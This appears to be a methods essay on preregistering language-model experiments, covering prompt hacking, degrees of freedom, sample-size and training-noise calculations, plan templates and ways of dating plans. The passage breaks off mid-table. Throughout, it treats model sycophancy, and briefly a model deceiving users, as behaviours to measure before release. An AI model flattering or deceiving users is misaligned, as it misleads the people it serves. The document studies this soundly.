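Some economists have drawn the opposite conclusion from the low cost. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, 2023) used GPT-3, an early large language model, in place of people in economics experiments. In one, GPT-3 was asked whether it was fair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. The experiments cost about $50 in total. Horton thought preregistration was unlikely to work for such studies, because its benefit is hard to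 see when a run takes "$1 and 30 seconds". Horton preferred "push button" reproducibility, which lets anyone copy and rerun the code and check whether small changes in wording alter the result.

Vaccaro replies that cheap runs make preregistration more necessary. At Horton's price, a researcher could try 100 versions of an experiment for $100 in under an hour. If the versions were independent and there was no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be 99.4%, and the finished paper would include only the version that worked. Vaccaro also notes that researchers widely support registering reviews of existing medical studies, even though reanalysing published data costs almost nothing, because reviewers have so much freedom over which studies to include.

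This is a good answer to the claim that registration has no benefit, but Horton's point about incentives is harder to answer. A registry works partly because experiments are expensive. A psychologist who wants to see the results before registering a plan has to pay for the study twice, whereas someone studying a language model can run the experiment tonight and register it tomorrow. Low cost therefore makes a plan easier to fake as well as more useful. Vaccaro would have researchers disclose their pilot runs and attest that data collection has not begun, which deters careless researchers more than dishonest ones. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a firmer solution, in which researchers register a test on a model that its developer has not yet released, so they cannot have seen the results.

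Horton's objection was also narrower than the quotation suggests. Horton wanted to use models to explore ideas inexpensively before testing them on people, and said in a footnote that experiments on language models for their own sake were a separate matter. A simulation that only suggests a human experiment hardly needs to be preregistered, since researchers can register the human experiment instead. But when the claim is about the model itself, a later study of people won't catch a mistake.

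The line about $1 no longer appears in the paper. In the February 2026 revision, Horton, Filippas and Manning warn that researchers can try many prompts and report only the favourable results. They call this "prompt hacking" and compare it to p-hacking. They recommend publishing the code and showing that a result holds under many changes to the prompt. For the snow shovel experiment, they translated the question into ten languages. They also had GPT-4, a later model, write ten versions about other goods and settings, and ten more designed to draw different answers. Each of the three sets produced 2,400 responses.

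Having a model write the variants is better than the usual robustness check because it takes some of the choice away from the researchers. But they still decide which sets of variants to run and which to report. Vaccaro warns that a finding "across three models" sounds general even if the researchers tested six and dropped the three that disagreed. A robustness check is much more convincing if the researchers listed the variants before running it.

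### What open code leaves out

Machine learning researchers share code more readily than psychologists did before their replication crisis, and many regard this as the right safeguard for work that anyone can rerun. Bell and Kampman distinguish verifying a result, by repeating the study with the original code, from verifying a conclusion, by testing the same idea with independent methods. Shared code makes it easy to verify a result but does little to help verify a conclusion.

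Released code also doesn't show how many pipelines came before the published one. Suppose a team tries 40 prompts, finds that one makes a model look biased, and releases the code for that one. Everyone who runs it will get the same bias. The repository will be a complete and accurate record of the final experiment, but readers will have no way to learn about the other 39 attempts. The team could publish them too, but researchers who discard an idea after five minutes rarely write it down.

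A sceptical reader can run new prompts and see whether the finding holds. This is better evidence than any plan because it tests the claim directly, but Vaccaro objects that it seldom happens. Reviewers have deadlines, running models gets expensive, and outsiders, unlike the original researchers, have to guess which alternatives to try.

Reruns also depend on the model still being available. Horton noted in 2023 that OpenAI had no obligation to keep offering any particular model, and by the 2026 revision the version of GPT-3 used in the original experiments was no longer available. The three economists reran the experiments on newer models, and some answers changed. When told to answer as a conservative, GPT-3 had called every increase in the price of snow shovels unfair, even a rise from $15 to $16. Given the same role, GPT-4 called even a rise to $100 unfair in only a few of its answers.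 The new run can't show whether the first finding was a fluke of wording or a real feature of GPT-3.

### Discoveries that nobody planned

At a psychology conference in 2018, Richard Shiffrin, who builds mathematical models of memory, argued that "science is post hoc". Most progress, Shiffrin said, comes from unexpected results that researchers explain afterwards, so preregistration should not be a general rule. Bayesian Spectacles' *Don't Interfere with my Art* reproduces the talk's abstract and replies that the conclusion does not follow, since researchers with a plan can still report a surprise if they label it as one.

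The bloggers imagine a psychologist whose new model of memory works for everyone except dog owners. She adjusts the model to fit and then writes that it "predicts" the effect only in people without dogs. The adjustment may be a real discovery, but readers need to know that it hasn't been tested on a new sample. The bloggers suspect that many defenders of exploratory modelling want to draw firmer conclusions than an untested adjustment allows.

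They concede that preregistration is less useful while researchers are still developing a model, and that writing the plan may not be worth the time at that stage. They recommend registering the later test of the finished model. They also describe a compromise in which one researcher shuffles the key measurements before giving the data to the modeller, who can then freely choose a suitable model but cannot adjust it to get a desired result.

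Machine learning has many discoveries of the kind Shiffrin had in mind. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) is a dialogue between Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart brings up a 2019 study of multilingual BERT, a language model trained on text in many languages. The study found that the model could apply what it had learned in one language to another, even one with a different script, and that this worked best between languages with similar grammar. Socart asks how the researchers could have foreseen which comparisons would matter. Zeny answers that such a study is exploratory and would not have to be preregistered.

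Socart's better argument is that if preregistration becomes a sign of quality, supervisors will steer their students towards studies that can be preregistered, and the field will explore less even though no rule forbids exploration. Zeny would welcome less exploration. Some proposals would create this pressure to preregister. Vaccaro insists that exploration remains welcome, but also wants conferences to ask researchers who submit unregistered studies to justify themselves. A fairer form would ask every author only which analyses were exploratory.

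### Speed and paperwork

Developers replace their models within months, and an AI researcher who waits for a plan to be reviewed may lose both the model being studied and credit for the idea. Gundersen acknowledged in 2021 that the extra round of review for registered reports would delay experiments, and that the format would suit only those that test a hypothesis, not theory or early exploration. Most AI conferences have one deadline a year and one round of review, which leaves no time between approval of a plan and submission of the results. Gundersen still thought journals should offer registered reports.

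These delays come from the review of the plan, which ordinary preregistration does not involve. Van Miltenburg and colleagues wrote that in their experience preregistration adds little work, especially where an ethics board already requires a similar description. They had no measurements, and a careful plan for a complicated experiment surely takes longer than they imply. But it need not take weeks. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, recorded three sets of predictions or rules, on 23, 25 and 27 August 2026. It also states which of its later predictions were not registered.

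Søgaard and colleagues assumed that reviewers would vet the plan, so some of their objections apply only to registered reports. Others apply more widely:

- **Negative results.** To show that a technique helps, researchers need one setting where it works. To show that it never helps, they would have to try every setting, and registration makes that no easier. This is true of sweeping claims. A plan can instead define a smaller one, such as "no improvement on these three datasets", which an experiment can settle.
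- **Flag-planting.** Someone could register an idea quickly to claim it, then never run the study, while others stay away. Van Miltenburg and colleagues answer that researchers can keep a plan private until they finish. Two teams may then do the same work, but the field gains a replication.
- **Old data.** If a plan must come before the data, each dataset can support only one registered study, and most NLP papers reuse old datasets. This is a serious problem for benchmark research. It hardly affects behavioural experiments, which produce new data with every run.

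The three conclude that researchers should preregister only where society can tolerate little risk of error, as in medical or legal applications. Socart compares this to crossing town, where one can run with a solid bottle of olive oil but not with a fragile vase. In most NLP research, a false positive wastes some computing time, and other teams soon correct it. Extra checks would also discard some true findings.

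That reasoning still holds, but more research now falls on the fragile side. Vaccaro points out that AI agents have begun to negotiate contracts and manage portfolios, so a mistaken claim about how they behave can affect people outside the laboratory. Some researchers have also managed to preregister fast-moving work. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models keep or lose during training, lists every registered prediction. For seven groups of predictions, the researchers named in advance a result that would refute them, and that result occurred in two groups. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports four preregistered studies around a single language model, and discloses that the researchers wrote the third plan after they knew the results of the first two. These papers show that preregistration is feasible, but not that it is common or that it made the findings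 more reliable.

### A working rule by type of study

The case for preregistering a study is stronger when there are more defensible ways to run it and when a wrong answer would do more harm. There is no reason to preregister a study that has no claim to test yet.

| Type of study | Preregister? | Pilot first? |
|---|---|---|
| New method on a benchmark | Only the final comparison | Development work serves as the pilot |
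| Open-ended interpretability | No, but register the follow-up test | The exploration serves as the pilot |
| Behavioural test of a model | Yes | Nearly always |
| Human-subject trial | Yes, before recruiting anyone | Yes, on a few people |
| Replication | Yes | Only to check that the materials work |
| Safety claim behind a release | Yes, including the pass mark | Yes, on an earlier model |

When an experiment tests a new method on a benchmark, the test set already protects the accuracy figure. A method also usually changes several times before it works, so a plan written at the start would soon be out of date. Preregistration is useful for the final comparison with older methods, because researchers may have tuned their own method harder than its rivals or may report only the benchmarks where it wins. A one-page plan naming the rivals, the datasets, the number of runs and, as Bell and Kampman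 suggest, the range of hyperparameters would remove most of the freedom to do either. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest collecting a new test set and registering the evaluation on it, which is a stronger check but takes much more work because somebody has to gather and label the examples.

**Open-ended interpretability.** Researchers trying to work out what happens inside a trained network may not know at the start what they are looking for. A plan would then take time to write without ruling anything out, so they do better to explore freely and keep some material untouched for later tests. *Natural Ungrokking* trained extra models from three reserved random seeds (the numbers that set a model's starting point) and did not evaluate, inspect or plot them, so that registered predictions could later be tested on them. The write-up can follow *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which separates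 predictions frozen before scoring from exploratory analyses and from claims formulated after the result was known.

**Behavioural tests of a model** benefit most from preregistration, because researchers control nearly everything and each attempt takes so little effort. Preregistering takes a few hours and stops them from improving a prompt halfway through. The main danger is registering a prompt that the model misreads or refuses to answer, so researchers should nearly always run a pilot first. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of word learning in small language models, registered four hypotheses after a pilot. The first would pass only if the result was significant in all nine versions of the training set-up. Researchers can also register how they will respond to a pilot's results. In one of Vaccaro's examples, they switch to harder questions if the model gets more than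 90% right. Researchers should report how many prompts they tried, since a pilot can easily turn into a search for a prompt that gives the result they want, which preregistration is meant to prevent.

A team running a human-subject trial, such as a test of whether an AI system helps doctors or students, cannot easily repeat the study, and neither can its critics. If the study is clinical, the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, requires the team to register it publicly before recruiting the first participant. Writing the plan also adds less work than it would for other experiments, because an ethics board will usually want most of the same information. A small pilot can show whether participants understand the instructions and how much their results vary, which the team needs to know to choose a sample size.

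A replication is quick to preregister because the original paper supplies the hypothesis and most of the method. Preregistration guards against critics adjusting the study until it fails and supporters adjusting it until it succeeds. Even a faithful replication leaves important choices open. Recht and colleagues could recover almost exactly the original ImageNet scores when they kept only the easiest of their candidate images. Anyone repeating their work should set the rule for selecting images before running any models. A pilot need only confirm that the code and materials work, and it should not reveal the main result.

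Søgaard and colleagues would require preregistration where mistakes have serious consequences, as they can when a model's release depends on a safety claim. The developer also has an interest in the result, and fixing the tests and the pass mark beforehand stops it from quietly lowering the standard if the model falls short. But the claim is often negative, such as that the model will not deceive its users, and the worst error is to miss a behaviour that exists. The plan should therefore set a minimum amount of searching and leave testers free to pursue anything alarming they notice. Preregistration takes time before a launch, and testers may stop once they have completed the list. They should first pilot the tests on an earlier model known to show the behaviour, or one deliberately trained to show it, because a test that misses the behaviour there cannot support a claim that the new model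 is safe.

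## Writing the plan: what to fix before a model experiment

Someone who preregisters a behavioural test of a language model must settle many details that a psychologist never faces. Vaccaro lists 31 researcher degrees of freedom in experiments with AI agents. Gringras (2026) listed 29 for a single study, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which tested whether six models score differently on safety tests when they run inside a scaffold, meaning software that lets a model use tools, check its own work or split a task into parts. Gringras preregistered the study, collected more than 60,000 scored answers and published a log of what went wrong, so the study is a good guide to what a plan needs to cover.

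### From the model to the stopping rule

The plan should first specify the exact model. "GPT-4" covers several versions that behave differently, so Vaccaro asks for the full identifier, such as gpt-4-0125-preview, and the date of access. For a model they download and run themselves, researchers should give the checkpoint's hash, a fingerprint of the file. They should also record which version actually answers. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers to a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because the provider had served Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. How people reach a model can also matter. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a preregistered study, found different rates of sycophancy in the ordinary chat interface and the API, which programmers use.

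The plan should also fix the wording of prompts. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. A researcher free to choose among those models and a handful of paraphrased prompts could have produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect behind them, and reversed the direction of 68.3% of the real effects. Even with the best models, honest researchers who picked one reasonable set-up at random would have reached a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Prompt choices explained less than 1% of the variation in that risk, so one paraphrase is on average about as good as another. But a researcher who tries several can still get a false result, because only one of them has to give a p-value below 0.05.

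The format of the questions can also affect the results. Gringras put the same sycophancy questions to models in two formats. Models resisted the user's view 33.7% of the time when they chose from listed options and 53.3% when they answered freely. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since code extracted the answer in the first format and another model judged it in the second. GPT-5.2 did best in one format and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The order of the options is another choice to fix. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) presented every question with its options in both orders because one of the models it tested, Gemma 2, had a 93% bias toward option A.

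Decoding settings control how a model picks each word. The main one, temperature, sets how much randomness is involved. Setting it to zero does not guarantee identical outputs, though researchers often expect it to. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran an experiment at temperature zero on the same day and got different results. GPT-5.2 does not accept a temperature setting, so a plan that fixes one value for every model needs a fallback.

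The plan also needs a limit on tokens (the word fragments models read and write) and, if the models use tools, on the number of tool calls. Gringras registered a limit of 1,024 tokens for direct answers and 2,048 for scaffolded ones, but a configuration error gave every condition 1,024. Of the 625 empty answers Gringras later excluded, 519 had hit the limit. If one group of models writes longer answers than the other, the effect of a tight limit can be mistaken for a difference in behaviour.

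The way researchers count refusals can create an apparent effect. Suppose an ordinary model and a fine-tuned one each get 200 questions and each give 20 sycophantic answers. The ordinary model never refuses, while the fine-tuned one refuses 100 times. Both models are sycophantic on 10% of all questions, but if the researchers leave out refusals, the fine-tuned model's rate doubles to 20%. Retrying each refused question until the model answers would give a third figure. All three rules are defensible, so the researchers need to choose one before they see the answers.

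A parser is the code that turns a written answer into data. In a side test of ready-made scaffolds, a faulty pattern-matching rule in the parser produced a spurious gap of 48 percentage points in factual recall. Gringras found the fault by reading raw answers next to their scores, and this check is worth including in any plan. Unreadable answers raise the same problem as refusals. On the multiple-choice tests, a tool-using scaffold lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1.6 points when unreadable answers were counted as wrong, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were excluded.

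Researchers often use another model to grade open-ended answers, and the plan should include that grader's version and full instructions because changing either can change the results. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge which of two models gave the better response to each of 500 prompts, keeping the responses fixed. Rerunning the same set-up moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. Using shorter instructions that asked for a verdict without reasoning lowered the score by 4.09 points. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly moved the overall score but changed 38.3% of the outcomes. A grader can therefore be reliable enough to compare two averages but unreliable on any single answer. Yorke advises naming a few alternative graders beforehand and running each twice. Cruder graders do worse, and Gringras calculated that identifying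 refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

The choice of metric can decide whether a study looks successful. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier attempt to predict how many times people would re-post a social media message. A model that predicted whether a message would get at least ten re-posts was right almost 100% of the time, because very few messages do. With the same data, the same kind of model explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts.

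Researchers should then name the statistical test and say which tests share a correction for multiple comparisons. In the study of access modes, nine tests formed one family, so the Bonferroni correction set the threshold for each at 0.05/9, or about 0.006. Splitting them into three families of three would have raised the threshold to about 0.017. The last choice is the stopping rule, which determines when data collection ends. It is easier to neglect here than in psychology because another thousand answers may cost only a few dollars.

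### One question, 2,430 experiments

Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how far such choices can move a result. It tested for anchoring, the tendency of a number that someone has just seen to pull their next estimate towards it. The design combined nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of mentioning the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers:

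9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications

For each specification, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index. Zero means the anchor had no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from strongly negative, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have reported a few of these specifications accurately and concluded that language models anchor as people do, don't anchor, or anchor in reverse.

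This shows that the choices leave room for almost any conclusion. Anchoring in language models may still be real, and Vaccaro takes no position on that. Some of the spread is probably real too, since a model may have learned the answer to one question but have to estimate the answer to another. Reviewers would also object to many of the 2,430 designs, because each uses one model and one question. Averaging over all five questions would leave 486 designs, and also averaging over all nine models would leave 54, which is still plenty for someone looking for a particular answer.

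### Three templates compared

At least three published templates can help researchers make these choices. Van Miltenburg and colleagues wrote separate forms for different kinds of language research, including one with 15 questions for engineering experiments. Hofman and colleagues' template is for predictive modelling, and Vaccaro's is for experiments on AI agents.

| Field | van Miltenburg and colleagues | Hofman and colleagues | Vaccaro |
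|---|---|---|---|
| When to fill it in | Before the model produces any output | Once before training, again before testing | Before data collection |
| Aim | Goal, hypotheses and key assumptions | Research question | Hypotheses, with each analysis marked confirmatory or exploratory |
| Model | Settings, software and hardware | Method, seeds and settings, in the second phase | Exact version, decoding settings, token and retry limits |
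| Data or prompts | Choice of dataset and how to split it | Construction of the training and test sets | Full text of every prompt |
| Measurement | Variables and metrics | Metrics, thresholds and rival methods | Primary outcome, test, decision rule and grader |
| Exclusions | No separate question | Filtering and missing values | Malformed, refused or filtered answers |
| Earlier exposure | Familiarity with the dataset | Any previous access to the test data | Number of prompts and models tried in pilots |

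Van Miltenburg and colleagues offer the most practical answer to the problem of old datasets. They argue that researchers can still preregister a study that uses an existing dataset if the model's output and people's judgements of that output don't exist yet. Their forms also cover details that the other two templates mostly leave out. Someone repeating an earlier study has to define a successful reproduction and a margin of error, and someone planning an error analysis has to say which errors they expect and how they will sample outputs. But the engineering form dates from 2021, before most researchers worked with chat models, and has no question about prompts or refusals.

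Hofman and colleagues split their preregistration form into two parts because people who build predictive models rarely know at the start which kind of model will work. Researchers complete the first part before training, when they define the problem. At this stage they can check the data for missing values but can't look at how the inputs relate to the outcome. After training and tuning, but before opening the test set, they record the final model and any changes to the first part. They can therefore keep developing the model without being free to redefine success once they know how well it performs.

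The team watched six PhD students use the form in 90-minute sessions. The students' task was to predict depression among American teenagers from a 2016 survey, which offered 12 possible outcomes and 24 predictors. They found the first phase harder. One wanted to register two versions of the problem, and several had to be reminded to commit to a way of transforming the data. One student registered a plan to fill in missing values with the mean, later decided that the mode was better, but kept the mean because of the plan.

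In the closing interviews, all but one of the six students saw benefits in preregistration. The students had just heard why a test set can be used only once, but when the researchers asked what they would do if the test score was disappointingly low, three described going back to the model and testing it again on the same data. Two thought they should be able to keep updating the plan. The sessions were too few and too closely supervised to show whether the form improves research, but they show that people can fill it in without understanding it. Jessica Hullman, a member of the team, wrote in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that the method is "still an honor system" and that nobody should treat it as a stamp of good science.

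Vaccaro's template deals more directly with the temptation to search. Researchers using it disclose how many prompts they tried in pilots, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. In a staged design, they also write down the rule for each later decision, such as adding 500 tokens of context if the model gets fewer than 20% of the pilot questions right.

Researchers who don't want to rely on one prompt can register a set of specifications, with a rule for combining the results. Suppose a team registers three models and four prompts, and the effect appears in ten of the twelve combinations but reverses in the other two. The claim might pass if the rule is to average the results, but it fails if every combination must show the effect. Gringras's results show why the team needs to choose the set and the rule in advance. In the main analysis, having a second copy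 of the model criticise the first one's answers slightly lowered the safety score, but in 74.2% of 384 exploratory specifications, the same arrangement significantly raised it. Gringras had planned 1,000 to 2,000 specifications and ran far fewer, so it is probably better to register a smaller set that the team can finish.

### How many answers the study needs

None of the three templates has a question about how many times to train a model, which is often the most important number in a study of training.

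A team suspects that fine-tuning a model on replies that users rated highly makes it more sycophantic. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In the comparison arm, the team fine-tunes the same model on replies chosen at random. The team expects sycophantic answers 10% of the time in the comparison arm and 20% of the time in the arm trained on highly rated replies.

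The team wants 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two rates and p̄ their average, 0.15. The standard formula for the number of answers per arm is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The first square root measures chance variation if both arms have the same rate, and the second measures it if they differ as predicted. With the team's numbers,

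n = (0.990 + 0.421)² / 0.01 ≈ 199

The required sample size depends heavily on the starting rate. A rise from 40% to 50% is also ten points, but detecting it would take 388 answers per arm. Starting rates are hard to guess, so the team should measure the rate in a pilot. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), pushback that contained no argument changed the answers of three models 0.8%, 10.7% and 38.6% of the time.

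Grading errors also raise the number of answers needed. If a grader mislabels one answer in ten in each direction, true rates of 10% and 20% will appear as 18% and 26%. The difference shrinks from ten points to eight, and the team needs about 420 answers per arm, more than twice as many as it would without the errors. The team can avoid most of this problem by using questions with a known right answer.

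### Why one trained model per arm is not enough

The figure of 199 assumes that the answers are independent, as if 199 people had each answered one question. Answers from one fine-tuned model are not independent, because they all come from the same training run. Chance differences in training, such as the order in which the model sees the examples, can make the model more sycophantic, which affects all its answers.

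In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe spending several weeks comparing recipes for fine-tuning models to reason in Greek, during which they built five new training datasets to improve a disappointing score. They then trained one recipe three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The gap of 7.7 points was larger than any difference between recipes that they had been trying to explain. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, although three runs give only a rough estimate. The language the model reasoned in did not vary between seeds, so the amount of training noise depends on what researchers measure.

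Suppose that in the sycophancy study the method has no effect. Both arms average 10%, but individual runs vary around that with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the team trains one model per arm, collects 199 answers from each and runs the usual test, it will get a significant result about 36% of the time instead of 5%. Collecting 2,000 answers from each model raises the figure to about 75%, because the two models differ by chance and a larger sample makes that difference easier to detect. Only more training runs can show whether the method caused the difference.

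The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per run and ρ is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between runs. In this example,

ρ = 0.04² / (0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 0.0125

With 200 answers per run, the multiplier is about 3.5, even though ρ is just over 1%. The team needs about 700 answers per arm, or three and a half runs. With so few runs, it should use a t-test, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating how much runs vary. With that test, five runs per arm give slightly more than 80% power.

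Many teams cannot afford enough training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, for 90% power, they would need about 11 runs per recipe to confirm their largest effect and about 40 for a smaller one, and they could afford neither. Most results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) come from a single model because retraining a model costs much more than testing it again. *SHARD* (2026) had two trained models answer the same 50 prompts five times each, and acknowledged that this does not replace retraining.

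A compromise that takes fewer training runs is to repeat one setting and use the variation between its runs to judge results from the others. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning set-up five times with different samples of the training documents. Any two samples shared more than 80% of their documents, so the paper treats the variation between runs as a minimum. One model is enough only when the claim is about that model, such as one a company is about to release, and not about the method that produced it.

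### A complete registration

The team's plan could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Fine-tuning on highly rated replies raises the sycophancy rate by 10 percentage points, from 10% to 20%. |
| Models | One open-weight model, identified by its hash. Five training runs on highly rated replies and five on randomly chosen replies, with seeds 1 to 10 and otherwise identical settings. |
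| Questions | 200 factual questions with two options, all of which the original model answers correctly ten times out of ten. The wrong option comes first in half of them. Full text attached. |
| Prompts | Each question alone and then, in a new conversation, with the user saying that the wrong option is right. Full text attached. |
| Settings | Temperature 0, a limit of 300 tokens and no tools. Up to three retries after a technical error, none after a refusal. |
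| Primary outcome | For each run, the share of the 200 questions that the model gets right when asked neutrally but wrong when the user backs the wrong option. |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | They count as not sycophantic and stay in the total of 200. The paper will give their number in each arm. |
| Exclusion rule | The team drops a run only if training crashes before the last step, and replaces it using the next unused seed. Every finished run counts, however odd its score. |
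| Parser check | A colleague who cannot see which arm an answer came from reads 100 raw answers. If the parser has misread more than two, the team corrects it and rescores both arms. |
| Test | A two-sided Welch's t-test at the 5% level, comparing the five rates in one arm with the five in the other. |
| Stopping rule | Ten finished runs. No comparison of the arms before then, and no extra runs afterwards. |
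| Result against the hypothesis | A 95% confidence interval for the difference between the arms that lies entirely below 10 points. |
| Secondary analysis | Three other wordings of the user's opinion, attached. The team will claim that the effect holds across wordings only if all four show an increase. |
| Pilot | Eleven wordings, tried on 40 other questions with models from the comparison arm only. |

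Restricting the pilot to the comparison arm lets the team find a prompt that the models understand without learning which prompt favours its hypothesis. Attaching the questions guards against registering a test that measures the wrong thing. Gringras registered a "sycophancy" test whose items turned out to be factual questions about the models, such as whether they use self-attention, a standard component of language models. Gringras then had to register a new set in an addendum.

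The exclusion rule matters most when a run goes badly. If Kirouane and Petrocheilos had excluded their lowest score as a failed run, their average would have risen from 73.8 to 76.3, and most of the noise would have been hidden. The rule in the plan keeps such a run because sometimes producing a bad model is part of how the method performs.

The confidence interval gives the range of differences compatible with the data. If it lies entirely above zero, the method increases sycophancy. If it lies entirely below 10 points, the predicted increase did not happen. If it lies entirely between zero and 10, the effect is real but smaller than predicted. Kirouane and Petrocheilos reported a similar result in a later, preregistered part of their project, where further training made their model obey a request to think in English 9.1 points more often. They judged this a real improvement but short of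 their registered target. If the interval contains both zero and 10, the study is inconclusive. If the method has no effect and the noise is as assumed, this design would rule out a 10-point increase about 85% of the time, so the experiment could realistically refute the prediction.

The t-test treats each run as one observation, so the result applies only to these 200 questions. A team that wanted to generalise to other questions would also have to allow for variation between questions. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) did this by including a separate term for each item in its statistical model and resampling whole items to calculate the uncertainty.

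### Two bad versions of the same plan

A vague plan commits the team to almost nothing:

> Fine-tuning on highly rated replies will affect sycophancy. The team will test several open models with a range of prompts, grade the answers with a language model and compare the groups using appropriate statistics.

"Affect" covers both an increase and a decrease. "Several" lets the team drop any model whose results don't fit, and "a range of prompts" lets it report only the one that worked. The team could also train one model per arm or twenty. An increase in one model on one prompt would count as success, and so would a decrease in another. No result could show that the team was wrong, yet the team could still truthfully describe the study as preregistered.

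The second version goes too far the other way:

> The team will ask each of the ten models every question once, with a limit of five tokens. The parser will accept only the single letter A or B and will count anything else as not sycophantic. The team will change no code, exclude no data and run no other analysis.

If the fine-tuned models begin their replies with "I believe the correct answer is", they will run out of tokens before they reach the letter, and the parser will record a sycophancy rate of zero in both arms. The team will then have to publish a meaningless null result or break its plan, and if it breaks the plan on the first day, it may not take the rest seriously.

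Real plans have smaller versions of this problem. The registration for *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a study of how sycophantic chatbots affect people's reasoning, named Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model that would code the responses. The researchers switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was cheaper and already provided by their institution. They had also planned to exclude anyone who gave incomplete answers, but 16.1% of participants in one condition left out a rating, compared with 1.8% in another. Excluding them would have made the groups less comparable, so the researchers recovered partial answers where they could. The plan would have covered both changes if it had named a backup grader and included a rule for uneven rates of missing answers.

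If a preregistered plan needs a repair that nobody foresaw, it is enough to report the change. Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024), in *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, call preregistration "a plan, not a prison". They registered the exact prompts with which ChatGPT would summarise a panel discussion, then had to add an instruction to put each speaker's name at the start of a paragraph, and reported the addition. For likely faults, such as a broken parser or a discontinued grader, it is safer to register the repair as well. Whoever makes the repair should not know which arm each answer came from, and should apply it to both arms.

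## Proving that the plan came before the results

Even if a team fills in every field of the sycophancy plan, a sceptical reader may still wonder whether the team had already run the experiment. Doctors and pharmacists would know if patients had been enrolled in a drug trial, but anyone can query a released language model and leave those queries out of the paper.

To rule out an earlier run, a reader would need to know that the plan existed by a certain date and that the results could not have existed before then. Registries and timestamps can date the plan, but if the model is already available, an outsider cannot date the first results. Vaccaro admits that asking researchers to attest that they have not started "does not guarantee compliance", but a researcher who had started would have to tell a specific lie, which colleagues or the released raw outputs might expose.

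### Ways of dating a plan

The easiest method is to record a hash of the plan, a fingerprint that changes with any edit. A blog post, *Pre-Registration for Solo ML Researchers*, recommends storing the hash with the plan and supplies a script that blocks the experiment if the two no longer match. This is a sensible guard against quietly changing one's own pass mark, but it proves almost nothing to an outsider, because the author can edit the plan and compute a new hash. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), one of several recent papers with locally dated hashes, offers them "as a record, not as proof".

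A hash of a plan is evidence that the plan came before the results if someone else held a copy of the hash at the time. Under the RFC 3161 standard, an outside authority signs the hash together with the time. OpenTimestamps, a free service, anchors hashes in Bitcoin's public ledger. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) used both to timestamp its plan on 4 August 2026. Because a timestamped plan can stay secret until the paper appears, a researcher could timestamp twenty rival plans and reveal only the one whose predictions came true.

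Many teams keep their plan in git, the version-control system they already use for their code. Git gives each saved change a date and an identifier computed from its contents and from the change before it. Altering an old plan therefore changes every later identifier, and anyone with an earlier copy could detect this. But the date comes from the author's own computer, and someone who holds the only copy can rebuild the whole history with new dates. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence when it calls its git timestamp an "immutable mark". *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) more candidly describes the same kind of evidence as weaker than an external registration. *Layered Mutability* (2026) placed its decision rule in a private repository two days before the run. It describes the registration as "self-asserted" for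 now and promises a public timestamp for the main study.

A public registry dates the plan independently of the researchers and lets everyone see that the study exists. Researchers who worry about rivals copying an idea can embargo the entry, which hides it for a set period. For *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), the researchers registered hashes of their files with the Open Science Framework (OSF) four times between 13 and 16 October 2026. They lifted the embargo when the paper appeared, so anyone can now check the released plan against the first hash. They kept changes made between those registrations in a private repository, so the dates of those changes depend on the researchers' own records.

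Registry dates can mislead too. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) describes an OSF entry that displays the date 7 October 2026 but was not approved until 10 October, after the researchers had opened the data. OSF approves an entry automatically after 48 hours unless the project's administrators act sooner, and they can cancel it until it is approved. A team could look at the results before approval and withdraw a plan whose predictions had failed, so the approval date is safer to trust. The paper's researchers approved their next registration four minutes after submitting it.

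| Method | What an outsider can establish | How researchers could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry entry | The plan existed on the registry's date | Run the model first |
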